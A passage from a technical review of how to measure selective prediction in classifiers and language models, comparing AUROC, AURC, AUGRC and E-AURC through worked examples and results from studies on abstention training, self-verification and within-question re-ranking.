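With so many ties, a threshold alone offers only two levels of coverage. The operator can reach the levels in between by answering a random share of the tied questions. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best possible rule may have to do this for questions exactly at the threshold, whether the operator fixes the risk or the coverage. The average results are:

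| Coverage | Selective risk with A | Selective risk with B |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 46% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| 60% | 15.5% | 14.6% |
| 82% | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

If the operator allows a selective risk of 5%, the system can answer about 46% of the questions with Predictor A and none with Predictor B. B's scores don't separate its 12 highest-scoring wrong answers from the right ones, so 12 of every 82 answers in its top group are wrong, however few of them the system gives. But if the system has to answer 82% of the questions, B's risk is 14.6% and A's is about 25%. A would suit a clinic that sends most cases to a doctor and needs the rest to be right, while B would suit a help desk that has to answer nearly everyone and wants to hold back the worst answers.

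A's ROC curve rises vertically to a true-positive rate of 0.6, then runs straight to the top right corner. B's rises in a straight line to a true-positive rate of 1 at a false-positive rate of 0.4, then runs level. On B's rising line, *t* is only 2.5 times *f*, well below the 8.1 times needed for a 5% risk. B would meet the 5% risk with the same curve if the model were right on at least 88% of questions.

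We can calculate the most coverage that a given AUROC allows under an error cap if we assume that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The ROC curve then never gets steeper as it moves to the right, so if it passes through the point (*f*, *t*), it can't dip below the straight lines from that point to the bottom left and top right corners. The area under those lines is (1 + *t* − *f*)/2, so *t* − *f* can be at most 2 × AUROC − 1. With an AUROC of 0.8, the limit is 0.6. At 70% accuracy, the best point that meets the 5% error cap is then *t* = 0.68 and *f* = 0.08, where coverage is 50%.

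If we know only that accuracy is 70% and AUROC is 0.8, coverage at 5% risk could be anything from 0 to 50%. With an AUROC of 0.9, it could be anything from 0 to 67%. At this accuracy, AUROC has to exceed about 0.94 to guarantee that the system can answer at least some questions while keeping risk within 5%.

### Which single number should summarize the curve?

Researchers who compare many predictors want a single metric, but they disagree about which to use. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed AURC, the average of selective risk over all coverages, in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. Unlike AUGRC, AURC differs between the two predictors above. If the operator breaks ties at random, it is 0.112 for A and 0.161 for B.

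They differ because AURC gives much more weight to wrong answers near the top of the ranking. Number *N* answers from the highest score to the lowest, and suppose the answer at rank *k* is wrong. It then counts against the system whenever the system gives at least *k* answers. When the system gives *n* answers, this one error adds 1/*n* to selective risk, which is a lot when *n* is small. But it always adds 1/*N* to generalized risk. Averaging over all values of *n* gives

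$$\text{added to AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=k}^{N}\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{added to AUGRC} = \frac{N-k+1}{N^2}$$

With 100 answers, a single wrong one adds the following amounts:

| Rank of the wrong answer | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest score) | 0.0519 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0419 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.0236 | 0.0091 |
| 50 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| 100 (lowest score) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

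A wrong answer at the top of the confidence ranking adds about seven times as much to AURC as one in the middle, but only about twice as much to AUGRC. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem et al., 2025) derives this weight for AURC, assuming an unlimited number of answers. If a share *u* of all answers score no higher than the wrong one, its weight is −ln(1 − *u*). This is 0.7 in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the start of the top 10% and 4.6 at the start of the top 1%. The weights average 1, so AURC is the model's ordinary error rate with more weight on confident errors and less on unconfident ones.

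#### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that this weighting lets a few answers decide a comparison. In their example, two systems classify CIFAR-10 photographs. One uses DeepGamblers, a method that trains a network to abstain when it is unsure. The other runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged output is. The DeepGamblers system had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC, but a worse AURC.

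Four of the DeepGamblers system's 446 errors were near the top of the ranking and caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 27%. The images in its most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so some of these errors may have been mistakes in the dataset. Language model evaluations could have the same problem, because even an automatic grader that usually agrees with people, like the one Steyvers and colleagues used, may mark some good answers wrong. Each of these would count heavily if the model gave it a high score.

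Traub and colleagues tested how often the choice of measure matters by comparing 13 scores on six image datasets, including house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They resampled each test set 500 times and ranked the scores by both measures. The three best scores changed on five of the six datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC. Statistical tests suggested that each measure's rankings were stable, so chance in the choice of test images doesn't explain the changes.

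Part of the difference could come from tuning, because the researchers chose some training settings separately for each measure. But the rankings still differed when they used identical settings. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the DeepGamblers score came eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC. The choice of measure therefore affects which score looks best, but the benchmark can't establish which measure an operator should use.

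#### The case for AURC

Franc and colleagues describe AURC as the selective risk an operator should expect if the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random. This is a sensible measure for people who see only the answers the system gives. A patient with an automated diagnosis wants to know how often such diagnoses are wrong, regardless of how many other patients the system sent to a doctor. Generalized risk can also be low just because a system rarely answers. At 1% coverage it can't exceed 1%, even if every answer is wrong.

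The extra weight on confident errors also has a practical justification. An operator can remove a wrong answer at the bottom of the ranking by raising the threshold a little, but can remove one at the very top only by having the system stop answering altogether. It makes sense to count confident errors the most if they are the most harmful, or if the operator plans to answer only a small share of questions. With a 5% cap on risk, Predictor A is far more useful than Predictor B, and AURC reflects this while AUROC and AUGRC do not. At 82% coverage, however, an operator who relied on AURC would choose the wrong predictor.

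Both averages include coverages that a given operator would never use. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging generalized risk over only the relevant range. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a similar version of AURC. For Predictors A and B, any range below 58% coverage favors A and any range between 59% and 100% favors B, so the operator has to know roughly what coverage the system will run at.

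#### Why E-AURC does not remove the effect of accuracy

AURC depends strongly on accuracy, so it can improve even if the ranking does not. Geifman and colleagues proposed E-AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, to make results comparable across problems. The selective risk of a perfect ordering is 0 up to a coverage of *a* and (*c* − *a*)/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. Averaging this over all coverages gives

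$$\text{AURC of a perfect ordering} = \int_a^1 \frac{c-a}{c}\,dc = (1-a) + a\ln a$$

For a model with 70% accuracy, this is 0.050, so the E-AURC is 0.061 for Predictor A and 0.111 for Predictor B.

Ding and colleagues object that E-AURC ignores differences in accuracy, while Galil and colleagues object that it still depends on accuracy. E-AURC does ignore accuracy when the ordering is perfect, since it is then 0 whether the model is right 20% or 80% of the time. But it depends on accuracy when a predictor gives every answer the same score. For a model with accuracy *a*, selective risk is then 1 − *a* at every coverage, so the E-AURC is −*a* ln *a*. This is about 0.32 at 20% accuracy and 0.18 at 80%, even though the scores can't sort the answers in either case.

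This weakens the previous section's conclusion that ranking seemed to improve along with accuracy. E-AURC was 22% lower for Yan and Guo's largest decision model than for their smallest, but the E-AURC of a constant score would also have dropped by 15%, from 15.4% to 13.0%, because accuracy rose. As a share of what a constant score would get, E-AURC fell only from 12.3% to 11.4%. The ranking may still have improved, but by much less than E-AURC alone suggests.

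For AUGRC, subtracting the value for a perfect ordering gives a simpler result, (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*). This still depends on accuracy, but dividing it by *a*(1 − *a*) leaves 1 − AUROC.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

So far, the predictors in each example have scored the same answers. If the models producing the answers also differ, the worse model can have the higher AUROC. Take the six answers from the first section, where right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, wrong ones score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and AUROC is 0.83. Now suppose the model gets the third question wrong but keeps its score of 0.6. The two remaining right answers, at 0.9 and 0.8, outscore all four wrong ones, so AUROC rises to 1. The model is less accurate, and the system gains nothing, because a threshold of 0.8 already let through the same two right answers and no wrong ones.

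Ding and colleagues showed this on a larger scale. They trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier that was right on 95.3% of the 10,000 test images. They then counted its 300 lowest-scoring right answers as wrong, without changing any scores. Accuracy fell to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981, even though the altered classifier makes at least as many errors as the original at any threshold. AURC did get worse, rising by 38%.

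They concluded that researchers should use AURC when models differ, and argued that even accuracy and AUROC together don't show which model is better at abstaining. Traub and colleagues' formula is a partial counterargument, because it derives AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC alone. With these figures, the altered classifier's AUGRC is about a tenth higher, so it is also worse by this measure.

#### The reply from 523 image classifiers

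Galil and colleagues answer that the altered classifier is artificial, because a real model that changed its answer would almost certainly change its score as well. They also argue that an altered model with an AUROC of 1 has gained something valuable, because its score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The score does have this property, but that doesn't help the operator. As the six answers show, the original model may give the same error-free answers and have a lower error rate at higher coverage.

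Their evidence from real models is more persuasive. They tested 523 trained classifiers on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the largest class probability as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. If lower accuracy tended to inflate AUROC, the two should have been negatively correlated, but their correlation was only 0.03. The model with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate.

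Although the correlation between AUROC and accuracy is near zero across all the models, it is strong within two model designs, in opposite directions. It was 0.84 among 31 ViT models and −0.68 among 28 XCiT models. Someone choosing between two XCiT models could easily find that the more accurate one has the lower AUROC, and would need the risk-coverage curves to decide between them.

These are all image classifiers, and language models may behave differently. For instance, AUROC clearly rose with accuracy among the chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested. The formulas in this section hold for any system whose answers are either right or wrong, but correlations and rankings of methods from image data may not hold for language models.

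Rabanser and Papernot expected temperature scaling to have little effect on which answers a system accepts, but it improved AUROC, often considerably, in most of the 523 classifiers that Galil and colleagues studied. With 1,000 classes, two answers can swap places in the confidence ranking in many more ways than in the previous section's three-option example. AUROC mostly improved when the fitted temperature was below 1, which sharpens the probabilities, and tended to fall when it was above 1. An operator who recalibrates a model with many options should therefore measure AUROC again.

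#### Can AUROC be compared between models at all?

Researchers give opposite advice on comparing AUROC directly between models. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) warns against it because each model gets different questions wrong, so each score is tested on a different classification task. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studies probes that detect a language model's faulty requests to outside tools, treats AUROC as reliable for comparing models with different error rates because the metric doesn't depend on how common errors are.

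If wrong answers became twice as common but the scores of right and wrong answers kept the same distributions, AUROC would stay the same. But replacing one model with another usually changes those distributions. A model that stops making obvious mistakes may be left with errors that are harder to detect, so its AUROC can fall even though users are better off.

This can happen even when researchers think they are only comparing scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that averaging many runs of a network, each with random parts switched off, probably changes both which answers are wrong and how the system scores them. Researchers can compare only the predictors by having them all score the same set of answers.

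An operator choosing between complete systems has to compare the error rates themselves. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict whether share prices will rise, fall or stay level. One is right 95% of the time but gives every prediction the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The other is right only 40% of the time but scores every right prediction above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. An investor who accepts a 5% risk can use all of the 95% model's predictions but only 42% of the other's. An investor who accepts only a 1% risk can't use the 95% model but can use 40% of the other's predictions. Lower AURC is better, and it is 0.05 for the 95% model and 0.23 for the 40% model, so choosing by AURC would mislead the more cautious investor.

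Two of the real classifiers showed a similar pattern. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold could bring its accuracy above 95%. The ViT model stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%. For operators who know how much risk they can accept, Galil and colleagues recommend measuring each system's coverage at that risk. By this measure, the best of the 523 classifiers could label 47% of the ImageNet photographs with 99% accuracy.

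## How much has abstention gained with language models?

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and the system withholds 20 of the answers. At best, all 20 are wrong, and the error rate falls from 40% to 25% (20 wrong out of 80). If the system picks the 20 at random, it withholds about 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones, and the error rate stays at about 40%. How close the system gets to 25% depends on how many of the 20 lowest-scored answers are wrong. In experiments with language models, results have ranged from close to the best case to worse than random.

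### Which errors get low scores?

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether small open-weight models can detect their own mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The model's answer is the option whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. One confidence score comes from converting the options' averages into probabilities that add up to one. The other, which Phalod calls self-verification, is a form of P(True) computed with a second prompt to the same model. Both scores apply to the same answers, so any difference between them comes from how they rank those answers.

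A third score uses the total log-probability of each option instead of the average. This can change which option ranks first, so Phalod evaluated the score on the answers it selects. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. ARC-Challenge is a set of hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Questions | Score | AUROC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
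|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average log-probability | 0.555 | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.886 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Total log-probability | 0.753 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Average log-probability | 0.593 | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.667 | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Total log-probability | 0.742 | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

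On ARC-Challenge, 60.2% of the answers chosen by average log-probability were right. Of every 20 answers that the system withheld at 80% coverage, about 10 were wrong when it ranked answers by average log-probability and about 18 when it used self-verification. Self-verification was close to the best case, since a perfect ordering would withhold 20 wrong answers and still have an error rate of 24.8% on the rest.

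Using the total log-probability gave an error rate of 23.5%, lower than any ranking of the original answers could achieve, so using it must have produced more right answers to begin with. The same is true of the two smaller models Phalod gives these figures for, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. An operator who needs 80% coverage is still better off with the total log-probability, which also doesn't need a second prompt. But if the operator can accept only a 10% error rate, self-verification lets the system answer 46% of the questions instead of 33%.

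On TruthfulQA, self-verification improved AUROC by only 0.07, and the system could still answer almost no questions while keeping its error rate to 10%. Of the half of its answers with the highest self-verification scores, 35% were wrong. Phalod suggests that self-verification may detect weak reasoning but miss fluent falsehoods. If the model learned a misconception from its training data, the same misconception is likely to affect its check. This is only an interpretation, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

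Some of the other models did worse with self-verification than without it. On TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 0.614 to 0.494 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 0.562 to 0.363 for TinyLlama. An AUROC of 0.363 means that wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones, so withholding low-scoring answers would tend to raise the error rate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewording the second prompt raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. An operator therefore has to test self-verification on the model, questions and prompt that the system will use.

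#### When every sample is wrong in the same way

Sample agreement can also miss confident errors. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) studied systems that translate questions into SQL database queries. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 questions about eight databases. Richardson counted the most frequent query for each question as right if it returned the same result as a query written by a person, and 45.1% were right.

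The share of identical queries among the eight had an AUROC of 0.675. But Richardson found no threshold that would bring selective risk down to 40%, because too many queries were wrong even when all eight agreed. On simpler questions, the model often wrote the same wrong query every time, and AUROC was 0.638, compared with 0.690 on questions that needed more complicated logic.

A judge that reads the query can catch some of these errors. Richardson showed another language model the question, the database layout and the query, and asked whether the query was correct. AUROC was 0.770 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.776 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlation between the two judges' scores was only 0.43, so they often disagreed about which queries to trust. Combining them raised AUROC to 0.822 and gave an ECE of 0.03.

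Richardson also had GPT-4o-mini review its own queries, revise them if necessary and state its confidence. This raised accuracy from 45.1% to 46.8%, but the model gave 99% of the revised queries a confidence of at least 0.9. The AUROC of these confidences was 0.637, lower than that of simple agreement between samples.

### How much coverage does a good AUROC buy?

To test abstention, Richardson split the 800 questions in half, chose thresholds on one half and measured the results on the other. The last column below shows the highest coverage a perfect ordering could reach at the target risk if 45.1% of the queries are right.

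| Target risk | Coverage | Actual risk | Coverage with a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% | 56% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% | 64% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% | 75% |

(The abstract credits these results to the pair of judges, but the table of results labels them "all signals", so other scores may have contributed.)

Coverage is low despite the AUROC of 0.822 because the system generates more wrong queries than right ones. At 27% coverage, it returns about 20.5 right and 6.5 wrong queries per 100 questions. These are 45% of the right queries and 12% of the wrong ones, so a right query is almost four times as likely to pass the threshold. If the model were right 90% of the time and the same shares of right and wrong queries passed, coverage would be 42% and risk would be 2.8%.

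These figures are also imprecise, because 27% coverage of 400 questions (half of the total) is only about 108 answers. The 24% risk could easily be off by 8 points in either direction. Richardson also calculated a threshold with a formal statistical guarantee. It worked only for the 40% target, where the system answered 16% of the questions with a risk of 22%.

The same study also found that coverage can differ widely between methods with nearly the same AUROC. Richardson trained a small classifier on features of the question and query, such as the probability GPT-4o-mini gave to the query and how many samples agreed. Its AUROC was 0.768, almost the same as the GPT-4o judge's. But at a target risk of 20%, the classifier let the system answer 21% of the questions, while the judge let it answer only 9%. The classifier's advantage may not extend to new databases. On databases left out of its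 training, its average AUROC fell to 0.661, while the judge averaged 0.710.

#### When most answers are already right

An earlier study shows what a gain in AUROC is worth when the model is much more accurate. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, introduced a method called ASPIRE and tested it on OPT and GPT-2, two families of language models that were already old at the time. The method uses soft prompts, which are short series of adjustable numbers placed alongside the text that the model reads. It has three steps:

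- Train one soft prompt to make the model answer better.
- Have the model write several likely answers to each training question, and mark them right or wrong.
- Train a second soft prompt to make the model predict these marks, without changing the first prompt or the model itself.

The final score combines the predicted mark with the answer's length-adjusted likelihood. In one example, a 2.7-billion-parameter model answered that vitamin C helps blood to clot. The right answer is vitamin K, and the model's answer scored only 0.1. The second soft prompt affects only the score, so it can't change the answer.

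ASPIRE raised AUROC from 74.61% to 80.25% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is the average accuracy over all coverage levels, rose only from 91.23% to 92.63%.

The second gain looks small mainly because most of the answers were already right. The older method's average selective risk was 8.77%, and its AUGRC can't be higher than that. By the formula in the previous section, a model with an AUROC of 0.746 must then be right on at least 73% of the questions.

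If accuracy were 80%, average accuracy over all coverages would be 80% with a random ranking and 97.9% with a perfect one, so even a perfect ranking could add only about 18 points. If accuracy were 50%, it could add about 35 points. For AUROC, the gap between a random and a perfect ranking is always 50 points. The 1.4-point gain is also more useful than it seems, because it cuts the average selective risk by about a sixth, from 8.77% to 7.37%.

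### Training a model to say "I don't know"

In all these experiments, a threshold outside the model determines whether to show an answer. Developers can also train the model itself to write "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. Such a model has only one coverage and one error rate, so it has no risk-coverage curve to compare with those of other methods.

Models that answer different shares of questions are easy to compare wrongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second gives far more right answers but also far more wrong ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered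 only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

For a fair comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured how many questions the trained model answered, then set the other system's threshold so that it answered the same number. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The main training method they tested was TruthRL, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its standard version gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

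Training can reduce risk by improving the answers as well as by improving the choice of what to withhold. To separate the two effects, let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the original model's error rate and *c* the coverage. Then

$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here *G*<sub>ans</sub> is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of answers given. *G*<sub>dis</sub> is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. A threshold doesn't change any answers, so its *G*<sub>ans</sub> is 0.

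For example, Qwen2.5-7B originally got about 40% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, wrong. After TruthRL training, it answered 72.7% of them. At that coverage, the methods compare as follows (the risks for the first two follow from the formula):

| Method | Withheld questions the original model got wrong | Gain from better answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average log-probability | 43.8% | 0 | 38.3% |
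| Threshold on P(True) | 75.4% | 0 | 26.4% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 86.8% | 0 | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 86.2% | 6.1 points | 16.2% |

Withholding answers by average log-probability was barely better than withholding them at random. Semantic entropy, based on ten sampled answers, was as good as TruthRL at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. TruthRL had lower risk only because its answers were better. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model got 84.6% of the withheld questions wrong with semantic entropy and 84.3% with TruthRL.

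#### Training for accuracy and then setting a threshold

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, ordinary accuracy training followed by abstaining below a score threshold should do about as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same models on the same questions with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then trained a probe to score each model's answers.

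The results were compared with those of TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO. R-Tuning trains a model to state after each answer whether it is sure. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table shows the average risk at each trained model's coverage, using the standard version of TruthRL.

| Method | Its own risk | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
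|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold applied to the original model without additional training. Accuracy training plus a threshold roughly tied with TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues also ran two versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and the threshold's average advantage over all three versions was 1.5 points. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, where it was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points.

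The threshold does make abstention easier to control, because an operator can move it at any time. Changing the reward for abstaining requires a new training run and has unpredictable effects. When the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. Raising it to −0.9 sharply reduced coverage, and raising it further had little consistent effect.

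Adding a threshold to a model trained with TruthRL can only lower its coverage, because the system has no answer to show when the model has already abstained. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes had lower risk than accuracy training plus a threshold when coverage was low, and higher risk near the top of its coverage range.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every setting, but it often made the ranking worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell considerably for scores that don't use labelled data, such as P(True) and semantic entropy. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues trained a new one for each model. AURC still improved in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and score, including many where AUROC fell. Judging the training by AUROC alone would have meant rejecting it in cases where it improved abstention.

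The risks may be slightly too high. A language model graded the answers, and when people checked 300 of its grades, they disagreed with 27. In 25 of those, the model had marked a right answer wrong.

### Rewarding a good ranking during training

Developers can also train a model to rank its answers well while leaving the threshold to the operator. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reinforcement learning method called RLSR. The model writes an answer followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. RLSR then ranks a batch of 1,536 answers to different questions by confidence and gives each the weight it would have in AURC. The weight is the reward if the answer is right and the penalty if it is wrong, so confident errors get by far the largest penalties.

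Luo and colleagues compared RLSR with two other kinds of training. RLVR rewards right answers regardless of confidence. RLCR subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from that reward, which encourages calibration. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, after training on similar questions. They don't report AUROC, so the measure of ranking here is AURC, which also depends on accuracy.

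| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLCR had by far the best calibration, but RLSR was better for abstention at every coverage shown. To check that RLSR's advantage wasn't only due to better answers, Luo and colleagues looked at questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR and 1.00 and 0.98 for RLVR.

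The size of the benefit depends on how the model generates its answers. For the results in the table, the model always generated the most likely next token. When it sampled with a little randomness, the difference in AURC between RLSR and RLCR shrank from 0.07 to 0.03, still larger than the variation between repeated runs. On six other datasets, covering subjects such as trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science, AURC averaged 0.41 after RLSR training, compared with 0.44 for the untrained model.

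Luo and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. Without abstention, all three trained models answered 57% to 59% of the questions correctly. The researchers chose each abstention threshold on 1,272 questions and tested it on another 1,273. No threshold reached the target for RLVR. RLCR answered 1.4% of the test questions and got 72.2% of those right, while RLSR answered 3.0% and got 78.9% right.

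These percentages are 13 right answers out of 18 for RLCR and 30 out of 38 for RLSR, too few answers to tell the two methods apart. Coverage was also very low for both, whereas a model with 58% accuracy and a perfect ordering could answer 77% of the questions and still meet the target. The RLSR threshold was already at a confidence of 1.0, so the operator couldn't raise it to lower the error rate.

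Changing the confidence score helped more than changing the training. Luo and colleagues took the model trained only for accuracy and replaced its stated confidence with the share of eight answers that agreed. On HotPotQA, AURC fell from 0.56 to 0.37, and accuracy at 10% coverage rose from 45.5% to 78.5%. Both figures are better than RLSR's with stated confidence, but the model has to write eight answers to each question instead of one. When RLSR also used agreement as its score, its AURC was 0.35, only slightly below the 0.37 from accuracy training alone.

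## Does a high AUROC mean that a score can choose between answers to the same question?

Abstention mostly compares answers to different questions, while re-ranking compares answers to the same question. A correctness estimate can be good for abstention and useless for re-ranking. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second once. The predictor scores every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0.

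There are ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which form 100 pairs:

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Points for the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | Second question | 81 | 81 |
| First question | First question | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Second question | Second question | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Second question | First question | 1 | 0 |

The points total 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. But all 18 pairs from the same question are ties, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5.

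A system that abstains when this score is below 0.5 answers only the first question, and 90% of its answers are right, compared with 50% if it answered both. Re-ranking doesn't improve accuracy, because all ten candidates for each question have the same score. A random pick is right 90% of the time on the first question and 10% on the second, which averages 50%, the same as generating a single answer.

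Even a perfectly calibrated score can fail to distinguish between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, with a predictor that scores every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. The predictor's ECE is 0. If half the questions are easy, the pooled AUROC is 0.95, but the within-question AUROC is 0.5 because all answers to a question get the same score.

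This may partly explain why, in the 2021 question-answering experiment, a score that performed well above chance across questions badly reduced accuracy when used to choose among candidate answers.

### Why pooled AUROC hides the problem

In the example, 18% of the pairs came from the same question. In a real evaluation the share is far smaller. Suppose a model answers each of *Q* questions *n* times. Let *p<sub>q</sub>* be the share of right answers to question *q*, and *a* the share of right answers overall. There are *n*²Σ*p<sub>q</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>q</sub>*) right-wrong pairs within questions and *n*²*Q*²*a*(1 − *a*) pairs in total. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of pairs that come from the same question:

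$$\lambda = \frac{1}{Q}\left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{a(1-a)}\right)$$

Here Var(*p*) is the variance of *p<sub>q</sub>* across questions. At most one pair in *Q* comes from the same question, and the share shrinks further when some questions are much harder than others. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

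With 1,000 questions, λ is at most 0.001. If a predictor went from guessing to sorting the answers to every question perfectly, and its comparisons between questions stayed the same, pooled AUROC would rise by at most 0.0005. Pooled AUROC therefore mostly measures how well a score identifies questions the model tends to get right.

When the model answers each question only once, as in most evaluations of abstention, λ is 0 and the AUROC includes no comparisons between answers to the same question. This is not a problem for an operator deciding which questions to leave unanswered, but such an AUROC provides no evidence about re-ranking.

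Some scores can't help with re-ranking because they give every answer to a question the same value. P(IK) does this because it is computed from the question alone, and semantic entropy does it because it produces one number for a whole set of sampled answers. Semantic entropy matched TruthRL at choosing what to withhold, yet its within-question AUROC is 0.5 by construction. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports within-question AUROC for only three detectors because all its other baselines give one score per question.

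#### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut measured how high pooled AUROC can get without any information about the answer. The data were 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each answer by the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other answer. The score's pooled AUROC was 0.873, even though it uses neither the text of the problem nor the text of the answer. Published values for probes that read a model's hidden states while it reasons range from 0.79 to 0.95.

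The same score has a within-question AUROC of 0. If 6 out of 10 answers to a problem are right, each right answer has 5 right ones among the other 9 and scores 0.56, while each wrong answer has 6 and scores 0.67. Every wrong answer outscores every right one, so re-ranking by this score would return a wrong answer whenever there was one. This happens only because each answer is left out of its own score, and nobody would re-rank this way, but it shows that a score can have a high pooled AUROC even if its within-question AUROC is 0.

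Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that appeared to predict, from the first four tokens of a response, whether the final answer would be right. The test used a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 256 answers to each of 128 competition mathematics problems. On a pooled sample of these answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.849, close to the published value of 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare, its within-question AUROC was 0.496. The within-question AUROC stayed near chance when Bulut applied the probe later in the response, up to 512 tokens in.

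A probe trained on pooled data might miss a signal that exists within questions. Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training, so the probe could no longer learn which problems were hard. The new probe did little better, with a within-question AUROC of at most 0.556. The little signal it found came mainly from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of these, the wrong responses were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had skipped its reasoning. The results cover one small model and only the early part of its responses, so they don't rule out a useful signal later in the responses.

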